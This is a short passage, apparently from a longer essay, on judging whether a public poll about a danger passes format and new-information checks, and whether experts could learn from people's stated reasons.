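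Judging by past results, the poll would probably fail the format check, since the graduates' medians differed by a factor of 600,000. If a poll passed every check except the one for new information, it would have measured a real and stable public belief, but the government would have no reason to think that the belief reflected the actual danger. If the specialists found something new in people's reasons, the experts could also use it to revise their own estimates.
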